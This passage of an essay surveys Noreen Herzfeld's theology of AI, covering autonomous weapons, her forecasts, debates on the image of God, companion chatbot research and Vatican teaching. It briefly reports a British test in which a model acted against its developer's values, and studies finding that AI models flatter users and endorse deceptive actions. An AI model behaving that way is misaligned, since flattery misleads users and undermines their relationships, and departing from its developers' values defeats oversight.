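In her talk for the Council on Foreign Relations, Herzfeld asked whose values AI should be aligned with, and urged religious leaders to speak up so that developers would not decide alone. In the British test, however, the model's behavior matched nobody's values, including its developer's, so choosing better values would not be enough unless engineers could also make a model act on them.

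### Weapons and just war

Who answers for a machine's actions is most urgent when the machine can kill. Herzfeld approaches autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, through the Christian theory of just war. She listed its principles for the Council on Foreign Relations. A war needs a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention and a reasonable chance of success, and it must be a last resort. Those who fight it must use proportionate force and not make civilians their main target. She added that Islamic teaching on war also requires proportionality and protects noncombatants.

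The best argument for autonomous weapons starts from a premise Herzfeld shares, that machines have no emotions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, expects these weapons to fight more justly than soldiers because they won't shoot anyone out of anger or revenge. Robert Latiff, a retired American major general, expects them to fight less justly and has called AI a "moral Rubicon".

Herzfeld wrote about lethal autonomous weapons twice in 2022. Herzfeld and Latiff (2022), in *Can lethal autonomous weapons be just?*, responded to a 2018 Pentagon strategy that aimed to speed up the military's adoption of AI through experiments and calculated risks. They asked whether the old precepts could guide armies in using such weapons. According to *Noreen Herzfeld*, a page on Notre Dame's technology ethics site, they stressed the limits of the technology in moral decision-making. Herzfeld (2022)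 gave a fuller verdict on her own in *Can Lethal Autonomous Weapons Be Just?*. According to the summary in Journal of Moral Theology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the weapons might remove human emotion from the battlefield, but they make war too easy and absolve humans of moral responsibility.

Herzfeld's first objection doesn't contradict Arkin, because she is talking about the decision to start a war and he is talking about conduct within one. Both could be right, in which case autonomous weapons would reduce the atrocities in each battle but lead to more battles. A government that risks none of its own soldiers has less reason to treat war as a last resort. But the same is true of bombers and remotely piloted drones, as Herzfeld half concedes when she compares AI with the arrival of air warfare, so this objection alone can't show that autonomy is uniquely evil.

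Her second objection concerns autonomy. If a machine makes the decision, the commander and the programmer can blame each other, and nobody can punish the machine. She calls this an accountability gap. A state could partly close it by law, for instance by making commanders answer for whatever their weapons do. But it would then hold them responsible for choices they neither made nor could have foreseen, which many people would also think unjust.

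Herzfeld's remedy is to keep a human in the loop. She repeated this on The UpWords Podcast while discussing a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of the company's AI, and she also opposed surveillance of citizens. She said AI targeting might have played a part in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran, but gave no evidence.

Her own account of modern war raises a problem for the remedy of keeping humans in the loop. She warns that AI could speed up fighting until people can no longer take part in decisions. An army that waits for human approval would then lose to one that doesn't, unless both sides accept the rule. An officer who has three seconds to approve a target also has no real control over the decision.

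### Her forecasts and the record of 2026

Herzfeld's calm about superintelligence depends on her view that language models have no model of how the world works. At Upper House she compared them with a child in a sandbox, who builds such a model by learning how sand pours, what gritty means and what happens when he kicks sand into Susie's face. A language model learns only from words and pictures, which are already one step removed from the things themselves. She concluded that its false statements will become rarer but never stop. Her illustration was a generated picture of Donald Trump praying with six fingers on each hand, a fault typical of earlier image programs.

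She also said that creative jobs will survive because AI works with "what has been, not what might be". Two months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers using formulas that look almost alike. A computer can work out the determinant quickly, but the proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent without the number of steps becoming unmanageable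 as the grid gets larger. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come in versions that a proof-checking program can verify.

No model could have copied these results from its training text, because nobody had found them before. So models are not always limited to "what has been", and progress had not levelled off. Her point about the sandbox holds up better, because mathematics consists of symbols and their relations, and a system can excel at it without knowing what sand feels like.

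Other evidence from the same month supports her. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

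Nobody had demonstrated AGI, as Herzfeld defines it, by November 2026. But she claimed that language models cannot achieve it, and the fact that they had not done so by then is weak evidence for that claim, especially after a year in which AI settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades.

Her claim about programming is the easiest to check. She divides the job into three parts: writing code, testing and debugging it, and maintaining it as circumstances change. She says AI does the first but may even make the other two harder, because a person has to find faults in obscure code that someone else wrote. Cognition (October 2026) built *FrontierCode 2.0* to measure something close to the later parts, grading AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic (November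 2026) published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. AI has clearly moved beyond the first part of the job, but at that score it still needs a programmer to check its work.

Some of her views depend on these forecasts. If language models can lead to AGI, the race to build it is not a waste of money, whatever its other faults, and programmers can't count on keeping two thirds of their work. Her hopes for musicians and craftsmen don't rest on the forecasts alone. People still go to hear pianists long after the player piano was invented, and they pay for a handmade chair because of its small imperfections. They may keep doing so however good AI becomes.

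Her other worries become more serious if AI is more capable than she thinks. She says people work from a sense of vocation and a need to be needed, which a universal basic income would not satisfy. More capable machines would leave more people with those needs unmet. A weapon that never missed would still make war easier to start. More useful AI would attract more users and consume more energy, although its greater benefits would also do more to justify that energy use.

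Herzfeld's dismissal of Hawking's warning is her view most open to objection. She has argued that strong AI is far off and that machines have no will of their own, but the broom in her own example flooded the workshop without a will. Her case against his warning therefore depends on strong AI being far off.

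## Objections from theologians and evidence on companion chatbots

Theologians who disagree with Herzfeld have mostly not disputed her forecasts. Edwards, who highly recommended *In Our Image*, noted that she does not discuss whether anyone could build a machine with a real mind, though he suspected she thought the quest quixotic. Reviewers liked both books as introductions. Weiss found the first clear and concise, and Michael Toy wrote in Reading Religion that the second dispels a good deal of hype, partly through humor. Toy also caught an error he considered important. Herzfeld writes that China gives its citizens a social credit score, but it actually has a loose network of provincial and municipal policies. The more serious objections concern what the image of God is and who can share in it.

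### Could a machine share in the image?

Anne Foerst, the theologian who worked with the builders of the robot Cog, thought that no human skill could settle this question. In *Cog, a Humanoid Robot, and the Question of the Image of God* (1998), she treats the image of God as a "performative", the philosopher John Austin's term for speech that brings something about instead of describing it. Saying "I promise you", for example, creates a new relationship. In Foerst's reading of Genesis, God promises to start and maintain a relationship with human beings.

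Because a promise does not describe human nature, discoveries about human nature cannot refute it. Foerst could agree with Cog's builders that people are full of mechanisms and still believe in human dignity. She accepted that the image therefore makes no difference in quality between people and animals, and so none between people and machines.

If the image of God depends on God's promise, nobody can discover whether a robot has it by taking the robot apart, and no engineer can install it. This is a strong case for leaving the question open. Foerst says only that people who build a robot like Cog are using creative powers that belong to their own share in the image, not that God has promised Cog anything.

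Gerhart and Russell (1998), in *Cog Is to Us as We Are to God*, replied that Foerst had taken the likeness out of the word "image". Cog's builders insisted that the robot needed a humanlike body to learn to relate to humans. By the same reasoning, people should need some real resemblance to God to learn to relate to God, but Foerst leaves them only a promise of lasting relationship. Gerhart and Russell compared this to "picking up a puppy at the pound". They added that such a promise sounds like the biblical idea of covenant rather than an image.

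In a note to her 2002 article, Herzfeld credits Gerhart and Russell with another complaint, that Foerst attends to people's relationship with God but neglects their relationships with one another. Gerhart and Russell make this point in a single sentence, saying that in the New Testament the image of God leads to the understanding that what you do to another person you do to God. Herzfeld develops it further, citing passages such as Genesis 9:5–6, which condemns killing a human being because God made humankind in his image.

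If this is a charge of neglect, it is not quite fair, since Foerst quotes Genesis 9:6 and writes that people are responsible for their neighbours and need community. The difference is that Foerst derives these duties from God's promise, while Herzfeld follows Barth in counting human relationships as part of the image of God itself.

Foerst's view has a weakness that neither of these replies mentions. She writes that a performative in God's name has no effect unless the listener trusts it, which would seem to exclude infants as well as atheists. She partly repaired this in her answer to her critics, *Embodied AI, Creation, and Cog* (Foerst, 1998), where she says that God's commitment is universal and that AI researchers who don't believe in God are still under his promise.

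In the same answer she admits she expected Cog to fail. She refused to use that expectation as an argument, because people who defend human uniqueness by listing what machines can't do have to keep shortening the list. Her example is Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* and later published *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

Herzfeld faces the same danger. Machines can already pass the Turing test, and if someone built one that also had bodily feelings, she would have to either accept it as a possible partner or find something else it lacked.

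Marius Dorobantu, a theologian at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, hopes that AI can help theologians choose between readings of the image of God. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (Dorobantu 2022), he says they have too many good ones. Each has biblical support, and comparing people with other animals eliminates none of them, because people stand out in so many ways. A machine that matches people in some respects but not others might rule some of them out. He had already argued, in *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike*, that what AI struggles with suggests that relationality is the key to human distinctiveness.

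The trouble with this method is that AI's weaknesses keep changing, and casual conversation is no longer one of them. He can answer that sounding like a friend is different from being one. But then he is using the relational reading to decide what counts as a failure, so the failure can't also be independent evidence for that reading. The same article cites the poor record of disembodied AI to support the biblical view of the person as a unity of body and mind. That evidence has also weakened, because language models have since improved greatly without bodies.

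Dorobantu's better argument does not depend on machines remaining incompetent. A conscious machine might have complete access to its own memory, have senses and needs unlike ours, and have a sense of time slowed down a couple of thousand times. It might talk like a human being only to make itself understood. Dorobantu doubts that something so strange could be called a person, and thinks it premature to discuss whether it would be in God's image.

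This supports Herzfeld's position even if AI is far more intelligent than she allows. But a Christian can't rule out a relationship with AI just because AI is strange, since Christians believe that people can have a relationship with God, who is stranger than any robot.

Dorobantu also reports a more welcoming view from the theologian Karen O'Donnell, who argued in 2018 that an advanced AI might have a legitimate claim to the image of God if the image is performative. But she seems to use "performative" differently from Foerst. For Foerst, God performs the act by making a promise, whereas for O'Donnell a creature performs the image by living in a certain way. A robot could perhaps look after a forest as God's steward, but it could not make God promise it anything by doing so.

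Dorobantu's latest work on the question is a book, *Artificial Intelligence and the Image of God*, which Dorobantu's university page lists as in press at Cambridge University Press. Its subtitle is a question about whether we are more than intelligent machines.

### Do the criteria leave people out?

Herzfeld chose the relational reading because she thought it left nobody out, but Barth's four criteria may exclude some people. Toy calls her reliance on Barth perhaps the biggest limitation of *The Artifice of Intelligence*. In his Reading Religion review, he notes that disability theologians object to making human relationship depend on physical sight, as the criterion "look the other in the eye" seems to do. He adds that ecotheologians think Barth ranks human beings too far above the rest of creation. He suggests that starting from Barth made Herzfeld likely to see non-human machines as a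 threat to relationship. Even so, Toy thinks the book succeeds on its own terms, because Herzfeld set out to discuss technology and not Barth.

The objection about sight is the easier one to answer. Herzfeld takes the phrase to mean openness to a fellow being, and a blind person can be as open as anyone.

A harder objection does not appear in these reviews. If the image of God is not a capacity, it is odd for Herzfeld to rule out machines because they lack capacities such as self-consciousness or bodily feeling. A newborn has little self-consciousness, and a person in a coma can't speak, help anyone or be glad. If missing capacities exclude machines, they ought to exclude these people too. Otherwise, Herzfeld needs some other reason to exclude machines.

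A partial answer is that Herzfeld reads Barth as allowing for speech without words. A baby's smile can count as speech, and so can a squeeze of the hand from someone who can no longer speak. Receiving help is also a way of taking part, so Herzfeld's 93-year-old friend can take part by letting others help her.

The wider meaning of speech includes many people whom a test of fluent conversation would exclude, but it still requires each side to address and understand the other. It therefore leaves out a newborn, whose first cries are not addressed to anyone in particular, and a person in a deep coma, who neither speaks nor understands.

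Her later emphasis on the body includes newborns more easily than a criterion based on self-consciousness does, because newborns have racing hearts long before they have a concept of themselves. But a criterion based on bodily feeling would exclude sociopaths, who lack the bodily feeling of empathy, and she surely would not say that they are outside the image of God.

She could answer most of this by separating the question of who is in God's image from the question of who can be a full partner to a human being, which her argument tends to merge. If God's relationship to a person puts that person in the image, then a newborn or someone in a coma is in it without meeting any of the four criteria. The criteria would then describe human encounter at its fullest, which even healthy adults often fail to reach.

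This lets her include the people she wants to include and keep her case against Eren, since a chatbot that can't act gladly is still a poor partner. But it leaves her without proof that a machine could not be in the image of God. She would have to claim that God has no such relationship with machines, and she can't determine from Barth's criteria whether he does.

*In Our Image* contains the beginnings of another answer. According to Weiss, Herzfeld argues there that people meet authentically when they "speak to that of God" in each other, and that computers lack this common ground. The phrase comes from her Quaker tradition. The advantage of this answer is that a baby can have "that of God", because it is not a skill. But if it is something inside each person, it looks much like the substantive interpretation that she wanted to leave behind.

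Weiss saw a related tension, because Herzfeld begins the book by treating the image of God as what makes human beings unique and ends it by denying any essential difference between humans and other creatures. He thought she should have stated this denial at the start.

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?*, the Spanish scholar Sara Lumbreras (2022) considers the possibility that the image of God lies in subjective experience, so that what matters about chess is enjoying it, not playing it well. She compares a chatbot to a cockatoo that has learned to say "I missed you". The bird may have feelings, but it says the sentence because someone trained it to, not because of those feelings. She recommends asking how a behaviour came about before treating it as a sign of an inner life.

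This is a useful test for Eren, whose affection came from training and from Ramos's own choices. As a theory of the image, it requires less of people than Barth's four criteria, since an infant can feel without speaking or helping. But it would also give animals some share in the image, and Lumbreras warns that the idea of an image that comes in degrees is dangerous when applied to human beings. It would also again put in doubt whether someone who feels nothing at all bears the image.

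### Do companion chatbots harm relationships?

Turkle visited Cog and found herself competing with another visitor for the robot's attention, although she remained sceptical about the project. Weiss retells the story because he thinks a computer is a tool that changes its maker. He doubts that Herzfeld's Benedictine advice about respecting tools took this into account. Herzfeld discussed the question at much greater length in her second book, and researchers have since begun to measure the effects.

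The most thorough experiment so far came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more engaging one. The researchers also asked some participants to discuss personal matters and others to discuss impersonal ones, and let the rest choose. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT.

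People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever version they used. The voice versions seemed to help at first compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to leave them less emotionally dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, which a critic of artificial lovers would not expect.

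The finding about heavy use is the most alarming but also the hardest to interpret. The researchers assigned the voice and the subject at random, but participants chose how long to chat. Heavy use may have made people lonely, lonely people may have chatted more, or both. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who used a companion over a week felt less lonely after their sessions. The chatbot seemed to help mainly by making people feel heard. Ramos described much the same thing when she said that she was getting her voice.

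These results are more compatible than they first appear. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening even if a habit of such conversations crowds out other company. Neither study establishes that this happens, and neither lasted long enough to test Herzfeld's prediction that the charm wears off. Researchers would have to follow people like Ramos for years to test it.

A study of flattery gives better support to Herzfeld's point about growth. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared eleven AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

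The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

This is close to what Herzfeld meant with her story about the baseball games, and the users' preference for flattery supports her suspicion about what companies will sell. But the experiments measured what people said they would do about a quarrel, not whether they reconciled. The models were also general-purpose assistants, so a companion like Eren could have a larger or smaller effect.

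None of these studies could show whether a relationship with a chatbot is authentic. Loneliness is one person's feeling, and someone can feel heard when nobody is listening. Herzfeld's first question was about what is on the other side of the conversation, which researchers can't answer by surveying users. A companion chatbot that made everyone happier would still fail Barth's criteria, some of which an unhappy marriage could meet. The studies are relevant to her second question, about how AI affects the way people treat each other. She seems to be right about flattery, while her broader claim that companions weaken human ties remains plausible but unproven.

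### The Vatican group and Pope Leo

Herzfeld has also worked on these questions with Catholic scholars. At the Vatican's invitation, twenty North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists in the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture wrote *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Herzfeld was one of four lead authors, and Dorobantu took part in the earlier discussions. In the foreword, Monsignor Paul Tighe praises the group for finding consensus but offers the book as a starting point for further discussion, not as official teaching.

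The title of the third chapter makes the group's position on relationships clear by calling consciousness "a sine qua non of relationality and intelligence". The next chapter is about AI that only seems personal. This position is closer to Herzfeld's in 2002 than to the emphasis on the body in the book she published a year before the group's.

Jordan Wales, another of the lead authors, also puts consciousness first. Dorobantu reports that Wales thinks AI of the present kind could never be a person, because a person needs an interior life. The group's approach and Herzfeld's agree about Eren, but they would differ over a conscious machine without a body, which would meet the group's condition for relationship but not hers. Consciousness is also much harder to check for than a heartbeat, since every test devised for consciousness in AI measures outward behaviour.

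Official teaching followed in January 2025, when two Vatican departments issued the note *Antiqua et Nova*. *Antiqua et Nova* holds that AI can only simulate the authentic relationships for which human beings exist, and that nobody should pass off an AI as a person. Like Herzfeld, it connects the search for companionship in machines with idolatry. It adds that an AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which had mouths but could not speak.

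In his January 2026 message for the World Day of Social Communications, Pope Leo XIV warned that chatbots can simulate a real relationship and mislead people, especially vulnerable people, according to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Fears Our Love for AI Will Leave Us Starving*. He was especially concerned about "excessively affectionate" chatbots, according to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Warns AI Lovers Will 'Invade And Occupy' Human Intimacy*. Later that year he published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. A commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas* notes that an encyclical carries much more authority than the 2025 note and makes AI part of Catholic social teaching in its own right.

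Leo writes in the encyclical that artificial imitations of advice, empathy, friendship and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful", a concession that surprised some readers. The passage seems to have delighted companies that make Catholic chatbots and apps. In New Polity's *On the Papal Endorsement of Chatbots*, the exasperated author says they kept drawing his attention to it. He prefers the encyclical's closing advice to cherish the places and times where physical presence matters.

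Leo's sentence is easier to reconcile with the evidence than a flat condemnation would be, since people do report feeling less lonely after talking to a chatbot. He still calls the friendship an imitation. Herzfeld could accept that, but she would find it harder to accept a product designed to imitate love, however helpful it was.
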